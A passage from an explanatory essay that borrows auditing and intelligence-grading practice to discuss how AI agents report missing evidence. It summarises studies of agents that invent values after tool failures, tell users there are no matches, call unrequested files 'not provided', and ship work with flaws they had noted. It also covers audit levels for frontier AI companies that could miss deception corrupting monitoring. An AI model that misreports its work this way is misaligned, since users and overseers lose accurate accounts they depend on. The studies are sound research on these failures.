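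EY and KPMG had different jobs, since a forensic investigation examines a particular suspicion in far more detail than an annual audit does. Wirecard relied on this distinction, noting that an audit typically concludes that the accounts comply "in all material respects", while an investigation typically concludes that a claim can be neither confirmed nor disproved. But asking a bank to confirm a very large balance is not a specialised forensic technique, and €1.9 billion was material by any standard.

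A clean audit opinion doesn't show an investor whether a bank or a trustee confirmed the cash. KPMG's report named the missing records, the years they covered and the people who had not supplied them, so a careful reader could see that the central allegation was still open. For anyone who commissions reports from agents, a report like KPMG's is more useful, even though it settles fewer questions. Its weakness was its length, which was made worse because Wirecard was the first to summarise it.

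### When a tool returns nothing usable

Agents face a small version of KPMG's problem when a database or search tool fails to return what they asked for. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested what a model tells the user when this happens. They wrote 1,024 questions in 16 fictional settings, such as a bank or a hospital. Each question asked for a value that only a tool could supply. The software forced the model to call the tool, then always returned something unusable. Retrying gave the same result, so the only honest answer was that the lookup had failed.

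Suppose the user asks for an account balance and the tool returns garbled characters. A model that says the result is unreadable is honest. The researchers counted an answer as dishonest if the model invented a balance, passed on the garbled characters as the balance, or claimed that it was not allowed to see balances even though the tool existed to show them. They analysed the 688 questions that fell within the tool's stated purpose, 86 for each of eight types of failure. The table shows the results under an ordinary working prompt, which told the model to base its answer on what the tool returned.

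| What the tool returned | Did it signal an error? | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| A redaction mark in place of the value | No | 45.3% |
| Garbled characters in place of the value | No | 23.3% |
| Outdated information or an unavailable value | No | 18.6% |
| A response without the field needed | No | 14.0% |
| No data | No | 8.1% |
| A response cut off before the value | No | 3.5% |
| A server error | Yes | 0.0% |
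| A timeout | Yes | 0.0% |

The model honestly reported every failure that the tool signalled, but it often missed problems when the tool reported success. The 45.3 per cent figure probably overstates how many users would be deceived, because it includes answers that repeat the redaction mark as if it were the value, which most people would notice.

Across all eight types, the dishonest rate was 14.10 per cent. The researchers then added a short instruction to the prompt that required the model to write a line before answering, giving the retrieval status as OK or FAILED, and to choose FAILED whenever the tool had not returned a usable value. The rate fell to 0.87 per cent, with 92 answers improving and one getting worse. Telling the model to verify the result, without giving it a way to declare failure, reduced the rate only to 6.54 per cent. The model seems to need an approved alternative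 to answering, much as an auditor needs the disclaimer. Sethi and colleagues examined the standard prompts of nine widely used agent frameworks and found that none included instructions for what to do when a tool fails.

The status line adds little output and a program can read it, but it may work less well in practice than in the test. Every tool result in the test was unusable, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have scored perfectly, and the figures don't show how often the line causes false alarms. The instruction also names most of the kinds of failure in the test. The researchers tried the status line only on their main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They ran some of the other comparisons on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. All four are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the smaller ones had higher rates of dishonesty, so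 the exact percentages may not apply to current models.

Evidence from a newer model gives some support to the difference between signalled and silent failures. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, audited 15 scientific databases through an agent running Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and confirmed 91 silent failures by hand. They observed that the agent usually disclosed an outage or a refused login but often failed to mention that a result might be cut short, though they give no rate for this. Most of the failures began in the software between the agent and the database. If that software passes on the first 1,000 of 10,000 records without a warning, an agent can easily describe them to the user as "the records".

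### Empty results that look like answers

An empty result is especially easy to misread because it can mean that nothing matches, which is a plausible answer to many questions, or that the service didn't understand the query. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) give an example in *SilentProbe* from a commercial people-search service. A search for vice presidents at companies of a certain size returned 28,417 people when the query used the service's own code, "vp", but zero people and no error when it used "vice_president". When the researchers wrote the company size with a hyphen instead of a comma, the service ignored that filter and returned 160,884 people, exactly as many as with no size filter.

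The researchers gave ordinary tasks to twelve models and ran the models' queries against live services. One search field accepted at least 18 department names, but its description gave only one as an example. In all 88 attempts, the models chose a term that the service did not recognise. In a further test, the researchers let agents continue to a final answer, and 94 of 192 runs ended with an empty result. The agents tried a different term in only 11 of those 94 runs, and none found an accepted one. In 41 per cent of the 94 runs, the agent wrongly told the user that there were no matches, and in 12 per cent it invented a figure. One agent answered that "5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies".

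Most of the answers included a hedge. Li and colleagues think this doesn't help much, since it passes the problem to a user who knows less about the query than the agent does. An easy alternative is to repeat the search without the filter. If the wider search returns millions of people and the filtered one returns none, the filter is suspect. The agent must then not report the wider total as the answer to the narrow question, just as KPMG declined to use December 2019 as a substitute for earlier years.

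Fixing the service is more reliable. When the researchers listed the accepted terms in the part of the tool's description that software can check, failures on the department field fell from 88 out of 88 to none out of 89. The researchers disclose that they are affiliated with the company whose platform carried the queries and whose checking software caught nearly all the errors that were reported honestly, which gives them a commercial interest. A separate audit of 2,501 public service descriptions, which does not depend on the platform, found that 40.1 per cent stated at least one rule in prose that software could not enforce.

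Search engines return their best matches even when the index doesn't contain the answer. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, removed the relevant articles from a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages and asked agents 557 questions whose answers were not in the remaining text. With the normal search tool, two Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5 said they didn't know in an average of 24.4 per cent of cases. When the tool instead returned a message that it had found no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information, this rose to 83.7 per cent, and wrong answers fell from 64.5 to 10.5 per cent.

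The message's wording made a large difference. On one of the two question sets, the share of Haiku 4.5's answers that admitted ignorance rose from 34.2 per cent with the plain message to 69.6 per cent when the message also suggested trying another query or answering "unknown". A warning placed above the usual irrelevant passages had almost no effect.

The stronger models mostly ignored the refusal. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 admitted ignorance in 1.4 per cent of cases with the normal tool and 3.2 per cent with the refusing one. They answered from memory, and were right without any supporting passage in 39 per cent of cases. An instruction in the system prompt, which sets an agent's general rules, worked better but raised the rate of admitted ignorance to only 17.3 per cent. So a clear signal of failure doesn't guarantee an honest report. These models could fall back on memory, unlike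 Sethi's models, which could not have remembered a fictional bank balance. Memory may be a legitimate alternative procedure for a question about public facts, provided the agent says that the search found nothing and that the answer came from memory. Otherwise, a user who assumes that the answer rests on the search is misled, even if the answer is correct.

It is also hard for search tools to signal reliably that an answer is missing. In the main experiment, the tool could always report this correctly because the researchers had removed the answer themselves. A simple detector that relied on search scores produced refusals in only 16 per cent of the unanswerable cases on one question set and 37 per cent on the other for one of the Qwen models.

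### Files that nobody asked for

In the agent-team study, agents could often have obtained the missing evidence by messaging another agent. Shekkizhar and colleagues recorded more than 2,500 runs in which agents with separate files and permissions worked together in areas such as law and customer service. Each agent could look up the others in a directory and write to them. In one legal task, the lead agent listed an expert's report and a spreadsheet as "not reviewed because not provided", although it had not contacted the two agents in its directory that held them.

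"Not provided" suggests that somebody withheld the files or that they didn't exist. "Not requested" would have been accurate, and the reader would have known what to do next. An auditor could not describe a document as "not provided" without first asking management for it. Whether an agent asked its colleagues depended mostly on whether the task named the documents they held, and much less on whether the agent had a directory. Whoever sets the task may therefore get better results by naming the files, or by telling the agent to ask every likely holder before calling anything missing.

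Agents can also be wrong about what they can access. One reported that it could not retrieve web pages because its browser tool was switched off, although it could have fetched them with a short script. Others submitted their work without waiting for colleagues' replies. The researchers used AI to tag most of the runs and checked the important cases by hand. They claim that these failures occur but don't estimate how often.

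### When disclosure is not enough

An agent may report a gap accurately and still deliver a poor result because it stopped looking too soon. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 100 scientific research tasks to eight combinations of model and agent software, and another AI agent judged the 800 runs. It found that the agent stopped searching too early in 54.9 per cent of runs. In 82.5 per cent, the agent identified a serious flaw while reviewing its own work and then delivered the work without fixing it. The AI judge agreed well with human experts on a sample of 50 runs, but the researchers are less confident in its labels for these two failings than in its labels for failings that can be proved from a file.

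One agent compared a simple method of forecasting a building's energy use with a neural network that had barely learned anything. It wrote in its own review that the headline result was "uninterpretable", but still opened the abstract by claiming that its method was 22.4 per cent better. Retraining the network or adding a basic comparison would have taken one line of code.

Another agent, running the model GLM-5.2, had to estimate the greenhouse gas emissions from producing argan oil. The main source was behind a paywall, so the agent never read its methods or data. After one unsuccessful search for the energy needed to press the oil, it substituted figures for rapeseed and coconut and chose its own values for transport and roasting. It disclosed the substitution under limitations. Fei and colleagues judged that this disclosure did not fix the result, because the emissions figure depended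 on the data the agent had skipped. The agent had not looked in ecoinvent or Agribalyse, two standard databases of such figures. Under the auditors' rule, the paywall would have counted as a limitation only after the agent had tried both databases.

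## Choosing between a clean, qualified or withheld conclusion

If the alternative procedures also fail, the auditor has to decide how the missing evidence affects the conclusion. It may make no difference, put one part in doubt or rule out any conclusion. Auditors use standard wording for each case so that readers can see at once which one applies.

### The decision table

The auditor first asks whether he has found an error in the accounts, called a misstatement, or has failed to get the evidence that would reveal one. He then asks how far the effects reach, or could reach. IAASA sets out the answers in a table.

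| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor has found a misstatement | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get sufficient appropriate evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

An immaterial matter leaves the opinion clean, whichever row it belongs to.

In an adverse opinion, the auditor states that the accounts do not give a fair picture of the company. This is as firm as a clean opinion and needs as much evidence, while a disclaimer gives no opinion. The PCAOB does not allow a disclaimer when the auditor believes, from his own work, that the accounts depart materially from the accounting rules, so he can't use one to spare the client.

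An effect is *pervasive* if, in the auditor's judgment, it meets any one of three tests:

- It is not confined to particular items in the accounts.
- It is confined to particular items, but they make up, or could make up, a substantial share of the accounts.
- It concerns the explanatory disclosures and is fundamental to a reader's understanding of the accounts.

Two of IAASA's model reports illustrate the second test. In one, a company's stake in a single joint venture makes up more than 90 per cent of its net assets, and the auditor cannot speak to the venture's managers or its auditors. He disclaims an opinion, although the problem comes from one line of the balance sheet. In the other, the auditor faces the same obstacle at a foreign company, but the client's stake is less important, so he only qualifies his opinion. Wirecard's partner business would arguably have met the second test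 too, since it reportedly supplied about half of the group's profit in 2016.

The third test covers matters that can't be measured in money. If the accounts don't mention that a company must repay a large loan in March, the reader will misjudge the company even if every figure is correct.

IAASA gives no percentage for a "substantial" share, so two careful auditors could disagree about a borderline case.

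### One company, several outcomes

An invented company reports a profit before tax of €10 million and total assets of €80 million. Its auditor decides that an error of €500,000, or 5 per cent of profit, would matter to investors. The company keeps its stock in several warehouses and depots.

A flood closes a small depot before the auditor can count the €100,000 of stock recorded there. Even if the depot was empty, profit would be overstated by only €100,000, well below the materiality threshold, so the opinion stays clean. If six such depots were closed, the possible error would be €600,000, and the opinion might not stay clean. The IAASB warns practitioners not to look only for errors that are material on their own, since small ones can add up.

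Now suppose that the auditor could not count a warehouse with €1.2 million of recorded stock, and that the sales and delivery records don't settle how much was there. If it was empty, the true profit was €8.8 million. The possible error is more than twice the threshold, so it is material. It affects only the stock figure and the figures calculated from it, and amounts to 1.5 per cent of total assets, so most auditors would not call it pervasive. The auditor qualifies the opinion. (The €1.2 million is not a strict maximum, because the warehouse could also have held goods that nobody recorded.)

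If the auditor had counted the warehouse stock and found none, and management had refused to correct the accounts, the opinion would still be qualified, but because of a known error. The auditor would then have to state the size of the error, so readers would learn that profit was €8.8 million. When evidence is missing, the auditor can only explain why it couldn't be obtained and which figures are affected.

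In October a faulty update erases nine months of entries from the company's accounting system, and the backup fails. The auditor can no longer check sales, customers' debts, most costs or the tax that depends on them. The bank has confirmed the cash and he has counted the stock in all the other warehouses, but errors could now affect the accounts throughout, so he disclaims an opinion. IAASA's model of such a report describes a similar case, in which the auditor was appointed too late to watch either the opening or the closing stock count, and a new computer system had caused many errors in the records of customers' debts that management was still correcting.

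An adverse opinion would be appropriate if, for example, the accounts left out a large subsidiary that the rules required the company to include. The auditor would then know that many figures were wrong, even if nobody had worked out by how much.

US and international rules differ when the client causes the gap in the evidence. Under the international rules, the auditor still asks whether the possible effects are pervasive. In the US, the PCAOB says auditors should ordinarily disclaim an opinion if the client's restrictions significantly limit the audit. It doesn't explain why, but a client who keeps an auditor out of one warehouse probably chose that warehouse for a reason, such as hiding a problem there.

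### The wording and the reasons for it

A qualified opinion must contain the words "except for" or something very close to them. Both regulators reject "subject to" and "with the foregoing explanation" as not clear or forceful enough. "Subject to" can sound like a formality to be completed later, whereas "except for" excludes something from the opinion. The PCAOB also bars auditors from saying that accounts are fair "when read in conjunction with Note 1". The notes are already part of the accounts, so readers could not tell whether the auditor was expressing a reservation or just recommending that they read the note.

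The exception must refer to the possible effects on the accounts. For the uncounted warehouse, the auditor may write that the accounts are fair "except for the possible effects" of the matter he describes, but not "except for the limitation on the scope of our audit". An investor could take the second wording to mean that the audit was slightly imperfect but the accounts were fine, when the profit figure may be wrong.

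The PCAOB requires the auditor to explain the limitation in the audit report, because describing the audit is the auditor's responsibility, not the client's. A note in the client's accounts is not enough, though it was all that investors in McKesson & Robbins had to rely on.

In a disclaimer, the auditor writes "we were engaged to audit" instead of "we have audited", so that readers don't think the audit was completed. The PCAOB also forbids the auditor to list the procedures performed, because a long list "may tend to overshadow the disclaimer". For the same reason, IAASA prohibits a section on *key audit matters*, which describes the most important issues in the audit and how the auditor dealt with them, unless the law requires one. Describing careful work on sales, for example, could make the sales figures look more credible than they are.

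An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole can't also give a clean opinion on parts of them, because such "piecemeal opinions" would contradict the disclaimer or distract readers from it. But a new auditor who could not check the opening stock may disclaim an opinion on the year's profit and cash flows and still give a clean opinion on the year-end balance sheet, because the disclaimer doesn't cover the accounts as a whole.

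The ban applies only to favourable conclusions. An auditor who disclaims an opinion must still describe any other problem he knows about that would have led him to modify the opinion. If he had found €700,000 of worthless stock in the company before the system failed, he would have to mention it in the disclaimer.

### Evidence that does not exist yet

A company may face a lawsuit that a court will decide next year. Nobody can have conclusive evidence of the verdict today, so the lack of such evidence is not a scope limitation. Management has to estimate the likely cost, or explain why it can't, and disclose the case as the accounting rules require. The PCAOB tells auditors to judge management's analysis by the evidence that is, or should be, available now. If that evidence supports the analysis, a clean opinion is normally appropriate, even though the company may lose the case.

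The auditor faces a scope limitation if management won't show him the written assessment of the case by the company's lawyers, or if the company has destroyed it under its record-keeping rules. Either way, the evidence exists or once existed. If the auditor sees the assessment and finds management's estimate unreasonable, the problem is a possible misstatement, and he has to choose between a clean, a qualified and an adverse opinion.

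Agents often use "uncertain" both for facts they lack access to and for things that can't be known yet. Suppose a user asks what a supplier charged last year and what it will charge next year, but the agent can't open the invoices. With a password, the agent could look up last year's price. It can only forecast next year's price, and it should state a likelihood with the forecast. If the agent reports both prices as uncertain, the user can't tell that one of them is easy to find out.

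Sometimes an auditor has enough evidence about every uncertainty and still can't give an opinion. IAASA allows a disclaimer in "extremely rare circumstances" where several uncertainties might interact. For example, a company may be waiting for a court verdict, the renewal of its operating licence and an extension of its bank loan. The auditor understands each of these well, but losing the licence could make the bank refuse the extension, leaving the company without money to pay damages. The combined effect on the accounts may be impossible to judge.

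Engineers face a similar problem when parts that work separately fail together. An agent that has tested three components of a payment system separately can usually test them together, and it should try that before issuing a disclaimer. The auditors' rare case applies only if the agent can't run the combined test.

### How hard the reporter looked

Clean conclusions can rest on very different amounts of work, so the IAASB distinguishes two levels of assurance. For *reasonable assurance*, the level of a normal audit, the practitioner does enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low. The practitioner then states the conclusion positively, for instance that in their opinion the company has complied with a law in all material respects.

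For *limited assurance*, the auditor accepts a higher risk of a wrong conclusion. The auditor may examine fewer items and rely more on questioning staff and comparing figures. The report then states the conclusion in negative form, saying that, based on the work performed, nothing has come to the auditor's attention that causes the auditor to believe the company has not complied.

Someone who had looked at almost nothing could truthfully write the same sentence. The IAASB therefore requires enough work to raise the reader's confidence by a clearly noticeable amount, and a summary of that work in the report. The report must also warn that the assurance is "substantially lower" than reasonable assurance. The summary is usually longer than in a reasonable assurance report, because the reader needs it to interpret the conclusion. Even at this lower level of assurance, a practitioner who comes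 across something suspicious must investigate until he can tell whether it is a material error. If he can't find out, he has a scope limitation.

Materiality is the same for a quick review as for a full audit because it depends on what readers need. An error of €500,000 matters just as much to an investor in either case, although the quick review is more likely to miss it.

A third kind of job gives no assurance. Under IAASB's *ISRS 4400 (Revised)* (2020), the client and the practitioner agree on a list of procedures, and the practitioner carries them out and reports the factual results. The report on these "agreed-upon procedures" contains no opinion, so readers draw their own conclusions. For example, a practitioner might compare 50 payments with the invoices and report that 48 matched and two had no invoice. According to IAASB, regulators, funding bodies and creditors ask for such reports,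 for instance to support loan or grant applications.

The client must confirm that the procedures suit the purpose, and both sides must describe them in terms that different people would read the same way. "Check the payments thoroughly" would be too vague. The report also includes a warning that the report may not suit any other purpose.

Agents could use all three forms:

| Form of report | Suitable agent task | What the user can conclude |
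|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | A closed question about material that the agent can count and read in full, such as whether 60 payment functions check who is calling | The answer is very probably right |
| Limited assurance | A quick search of a large collection, such as looking for contradictions in 500 documents | The described search found no problem, but there may be some |
| Agreed-upon procedures | A list of steps, such as running a test suite or comparing two customer lists | Only that the steps gave these results |

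Using these forms of wording does not make an agent a licensed auditor. An agent that reviews another team's code can be in roughly the same position as the practitioner, but when it vouches for code it has just written, its statement is what auditors call a representation. The IAASB does not let practitioners substitute a representation for other evidence they could reasonably expect to get.

When an agent reports on its own work, it should normally state what it did and found, and withhold a conclusion. "I changed the login function, ran these 212 tests on this version, and all 212 passed" gives facts that the user can check. "The login function is now secure" adds a conclusion that the user has only the agent's word for. However, a user without technical knowledge may not know what 212 passed tests mean. Such a user needs a conclusion, preferably from a second reviewer.

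One report can combine these forms of conclusion. The IAASB allows separate conclusions, with different levels of assurance, on different aspects of the same subject. An agent could read every payment function closely and only skim the rest of the code, provided it reported each result in a separate sentence and stated the level of assurance for each.

### A proposal to state the level for AI companies

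*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies assurance levels to the companies that build the most capable AI systems. It proposes that independent auditors use confidential information to check these companies' safety and security claims, and that they state one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in every report.

| Level | Length of the work | What the auditor can see | What the audit could still miss |
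|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system, through the interface that programmers use, plus a few internal documents | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Several key systems in more depth, samples of training logs, and staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and any process or decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
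| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout the company, with unannounced inspections | Completely new methods of evasion |

"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as the minimum for frontier AI companies and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible as of January 2026. Its cost estimates, which it describes as highly uncertain, range from $300,000–600,000 for an AAL-1 audit to several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

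Each report should also state its scope, conclusions, reservations and reasoning. If anything was excluded, the report should say what and why, such as denied access. The sample AAL-1 conclusion takes only one sentence to give the length of the work (three weeks), the kind of access and the finding that the auditors saw no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

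The last column of the table is the most useful part for people who design agents' reports. In it, Brundage and colleagues list what an audit at each level cannot detect. An agent could do the same with a line such as "I searched for known unsafe commands, so I would not have noticed a flaw in the program's logic."

The levels have a weakness as a model, because they combine how sure the auditor is with how much they examined. AAL-1 covers one system, while AAL-3 covers the whole company. The IAASB separates the two, so a practitioner can give reasonable assurance about something very small. Agents should separate them too, since they often get narrow questions that they can answer with near certainty.

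Brundage and colleagues look at the whole company because an audit of its best-behaved product can be accurate and still mislead readers who take that product as typical. Similarly, an agent that carefully checks a project's main folder can mislead readers who assume the rest of the project is like it.

Some authors want auditors to "make adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without a good reason, and they cite the international and US standards on modified opinions as precedents. Those standards support only part of this. The IAASB, which sets the international standards, accepts that a refusal can itself count as evidence, but a refusal alone does not justify an adverse opinion, because the auditor has not established that anything is wrong. Likewise, an agent that can't open a folder should not report that the folder contains a fault.

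### Forms that an agent could use

The auditors' table gives five possible answers to the earlier question of whether every payment function checks who is calling it. In this example, the code contains 60 payment functions.

| Auditor's form | An agent's version |
|---|---|
| Clean | "All 60 payment functions check who is calling." |
| Qualified, evidence missing | "The payment functions check who is calling, except possibly the 4 in the refunds folder. It is encrypted and I have no key, so those 4 may let anyone issue a refund." |
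| Qualified, known problem | "The payment functions check who is calling, except the one that reprints old receipts, which accepts any caller." |
| Adverse | "No. 41 of the 60 payment functions accept any caller." |
| Disclaimer | "I can't say whether the payment functions check who is calling. All 60 leave the check to a shared library that is missing from the folder." |

In the last case the agent has read all 60 functions and has 60 of the 61 files, or more than 98 per cent, but it can't reach a conclusion because every function depends on the missing file. A program that chose the form of conclusion from coverage alone would get this wrong. In the second case coverage is lower, at 56 out of 60, but the agent can still give a qualified answer because the other functions don't depend on the refunds folder.

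The number of faults is just as poor a guide. If the one unprotected function could transfer a customer's whole balance, "all except one" would be a bad answer to a question about security. The report should start with "No", because the fault would be fundamental to what the user wants to know.

The auditors' wording rules mostly apply to AI agents too. "Subject to further verification" and "results may vary" have the same defect as the banned phrases, because the user can't learn from them what might be wrong. The version in the table is better than "I had limited access to the refunds folder" because it ties the exception to the possible effect rather than the limitation, and the user can act on knowing that anyone may be able to issue a refund. In a disclaimer, "You asked me to review the payment functions" is safer than "I reviewed the payment functions". If the agent found an unprotected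 function before discovering that the library is missing, it must report that fault along with the disclaimer.

The bans on listing procedures and on approving parts are harder to justify. They suit investors, who read one short opinion and can't ask for the rest. A user whose agent got stuck halfway needs to know what it did, or the next agent will repeat the work. After the disclaimer, the agent can list what it did under a heading that makes clear the list supports no overall conclusion. Approving parts is reasonable if the user asked about them separately from the start. If the user asked one question about the whole, an agent that answers only the easy parts is answering a different question without saying so.

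A fixed label at the top of each report, such as CLEAN, QUALIFIED or NO CONCLUSION, would let other software sort them. Auditors use headings similarly, and IAASA wants their form and content to be consistent so that unusual cases stand out. But IAASB does not let a practitioner give a conclusion as a symbol without a written report supporting it, and an agent that puts a green tick beside a task should provide one too.

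There is some evidence that labels help. In a test by Sethi and colleagues, a simple choice between OK and FAILED sharply reduced dishonest answers. But the models only had to notice an unusable tool result. Choosing between a qualified answer and a disclaimer requires judging what depends on the missing evidence, and the test doesn't show that models can do this. A disclaimer can also have less effect if readers see it too often, as happens with government departments that receive one every year.

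### Who decides what is material

The obvious objection to this approach is that auditors have established criteria and thresholds, and agents don't. Accounting rules define how to value stock, and long practice has produced rough thresholds for materiality. Someone who asks an agent to tidy a database or summarise the research on a drug supplies no criteria for judging the work and no threshold for materiality. The agent then has no standard to measure its work against and can decide for itself which shortcomings are material. Even in the narrower field of auditing AI companies, Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist, and that nobody has agreed how large a change in a system should trigger a new review.

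The rules for financial accounts don't address this problem, but the IAASB's rules for other kinds of assurance do, because practitioners faced it with subjects such as sustainability and hospital care. Practitioners may use criteria written for a single job, provided the criteria are relevant, complete, neutral, understandable, and reliable enough that different people applying them would get similar results. It helps if the intended readers confirm that the criteria suit their purpose, and the report must warn that the results may not suit other purposes.

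An auditor setting a threshold has to guess the common needs of thousands of investors he can't consult. An agent usually has one reader, who also set the task, so it can ask, "What size or kind of mistake would change your decision?" For a review of supplier contracts, the answer might be a sum of money. For the payment functions, it might be any function that can move money unchecked, however small the sum.

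A user in a hurry may not know the answer, or may not be there to ask. The agent can then choose a threshold itself and state it beside the conclusion, for example "I ignored differences below €1,000." It should record the threshold before it looks at the results, since otherwise it could pick a figure just above the largest error it found.

A threshold doesn't remove all judgment. IAASB gives the example of a hospital emergency department that practitioners assess on its speed, quality, patient numbers and cost. If it meets three of these criteria and narrowly misses the fourth, they still have to decide whether it gives value for money overall. IAASB also suggests that practitioners may need to test further when a result is close to the threshold, such as a 9 per cent error rate where the criteria allow 10 per cent, because the true rate could easily be higher.

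Some tasks, such as "Tell me what is interesting in these files", have no criteria that two people would apply alike. Lowering the level of assurance doesn't help, because the IAASB holds that a subject unfit for reasonable assurance is also unfit for limited assurance. The agent can look for a part of the task that does have criteria, such as whether any file contains customers' bank details, and give a conclusion on that part alone. For the rest, it can report what it read and found, and leave the conclusion to the user.

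The user may also pass the report on to someone with different needs, so the threshold has to travel with the conclusion.

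## Describing how good the sources are

An agent that reviews 60 payment functions can read the code directly, but an agent asked whether a chemical plant abroad has stopped production depends on news articles, databases and perhaps other agents. If it answers "the plant closed in May", the user can't tell whether that came from a court filing or an anonymous post. Intelligence services have the same problem with informants, and they use short codes and written descriptions to tell readers how good a source is.

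### The Admiralty code

The code takes its name from the British Admiralty, whose naval intelligence staff used it in the Second World War. NATO countries still use versions of it. Each report gets a letter for the reliability of the source and a number for the credibility of the information. The definitions below follow the US Army's 2006 field manual on collecting intelligence from people.

| Letter | The source | Number | The information |
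|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reliable: no doubts, and a record of complete reliability | 1 | Confirmed by independent sources, logical, and consistent with other information |
| B | Usually reliable: minor doubts, valid information most of the time | 2 | Probably true: unconfirmed, but logical and consistent |
| C | Fairly reliable: some doubts, valid information in the past | 3 | Possibly true: unconfirmed, reasonably logical, agrees with some other information |
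| D | Not usually reliable: significant doubts, some valid information in the past | 4 | Doubtful: unconfirmed, possible but not logical, with no other information on the subject |
| E | Unreliable: a record of invalid information | 5 | Improbable: unconfirmed, not logical, and contradicted by other information |
| F | No basis for a judgment | 6 | No basis for a judgment |

F and 6 come last but are not the worst grades. A new informant starts at F because nobody knows his record yet.

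Three invented reports about the chemical plant show how the grades work. The first is graded A1. An electrician at the plant, whose reports have all proved right for six years, says that production stopped on Monday. Satellite images show cold chimneys, and the grid operator's figures show that the plant's power demand fell that day.

The same electrician then reports that the owner has secretly sold the plant to a foreign government. The land register contradicts the report, and the owner has just borrowed money to replace the boilers, which would make no sense if he had sold the plant. The report is rated A5. The electrician may be honest but repeating canteen gossip.

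Finally, an anonymous account created last week posts that production stopped on Monday. Nothing is known about the author, but the images and the grid figures confirm the claim, so the post is rated F1.

Analysts should judge the source and the information separately, because honest people make mistakes and liars sometimes tell the truth. If they gave the electrician's second report a good number for credibility because he had a good letter for reliability, they would count his reputation twice and hide the report's contradiction with the land register.

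### Tests of the code

People find it hard to separate the two judgments. In a 1968 research note for the US Army, Baker, McKendry and Mace studied how Army personnel used the scales. Most of the grades paired a letter with the number at the same level, such as B with 2 or C with 3. When that happens, the second scale adds almost no information.

Samet (1975), also working for the Army, asked officers with intelligence training how likely reports with different grades were to be true. The number in a grade influenced their answers more than the letter did, and officers differed widely in the probability they gave the same grade.

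Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving Information Evaluation for Intelligence Production*, criticise the design of the scales. Terms such as "usually reliable" have no agreed numerical meaning, and a single letter can't show that a source is more reliable on some subjects than others. The electrician deserves an A on whether the machines are running, but perhaps not on who owns the company.

Mandel, Irwin and colleagues later ran two experiments with 25 and 27 professional intelligence analysts. The analysts saw every combination of letter and number, with no report attached, and estimated the probability that information with that grade was accurate. They judged some combinations twice. The more the letter and the number conflicted, the less the analysts agreed with each other and with their own earlier answers. They sensibly placed "cannot be judged" between the favourable and unfavourable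 grades.

These groups were small, and analysts at work would also see the report itself. Still, the results are a problem for the code, because readers interpret grades such as A5 and F1 least consistently, and those grades are the reason for having two scales. An agent could easily grade every source, and software could sort sources by grade, but a user would learn more from one sentence explaining why the letter and the number differ.

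### Curveball and circular reporting

A grade also describes one report at a time, so it can't show that several reports come from the same person. In the Curveball case, reports that came from one person helped to mislead the US government. The main account is the 2005 report of the WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush appointed to examine US intelligence on weapons of mass destruction.

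Curveball was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany and described mobile laboratories in which Iraq supposedly made biological weapons. German intelligence questioned him and passed his information to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. The DIA did not check whether he was trustworthy, because it regarded that as the Germans' job. Other agencies saw official US reports and could easily assume that somebody had vetted the source.

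In the autumn of 2002, a German official warned a senior CIA officer that Curveball might be a fabricator. CIA staff argued about him for months, but the reports stayed in circulation without a warning, and Secretary of State Colin Powell used Curveball's claims in his speech to the United Nations in February 2003. The CIA's two most senior officials denied that the German official's warning had reached them. The CIA and the DIA withdrew the reports in 2004, and Curveball publicly admitted in 2011 that he had lied.

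A second informant seemed to support him. In May 2002 the DIA concluded that this man was also a fabricator and issued a notice about him. But it did not withdraw his original report or link the notice to it, so people could read the report without seeing the warning. Analysts used the report in the October estimate on Iraq, and Powell also relied on it.

The Commission also criticised the daily briefings that senior officials received about Iraq's weapons for repeating the same claims under striking headlines, which made very few sources look like many corroborating reports. This is *circular reporting*, in which one claim reaches the reader by several routes and looks like independent confirmation.

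Three reports support a claim much more strongly if they are independent than if they all repeat one informant. Suppose an official thinks a claim has a 20 per cent chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4, and each independent report is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Three such reports multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, giving 27 to 4, or about 87 per cent. If all three repeat one informant, they multiply the odds by 3 only once, giving 3 to 4, or about 43 per cent.

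In *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment*, Kantor, Egan and colleagues (2017) studied warnings about cyberattacks, which organisations pass on to each other quickly. As a partial remedy, they suggest that every report should state whether it is the first about an incident or derives from an earlier one. One system administrator told them that a state warning centre had asked his organisation to check its own logs, because finding the same traces there would raise the centre's confidence. Finding them would corroborate the warning because the logs are new evidence, which a forwarded copy of the warning is not.

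An agent can also make one source look like several when it cites web pages. If it finds a plant's closure reported in five articles and four of them cite the fifth, it has one source for the closure. It should say so, and say whether it opened the fifth article.

### Written descriptions in the US directives

Current US rules call for analysts to describe sources in prose. In January 2015, ODNI issued *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (Intelligence Community Directive 206), replacing its first directive on sourcing, from October 2007. Analysts are told to follow it in Directive 203, which covers analytic standards. The analyst writes a *source descriptor*, a brief account of whatever affects one source's quality or credibility. The descriptor should appear in the main text or, failing that, in the endnote.

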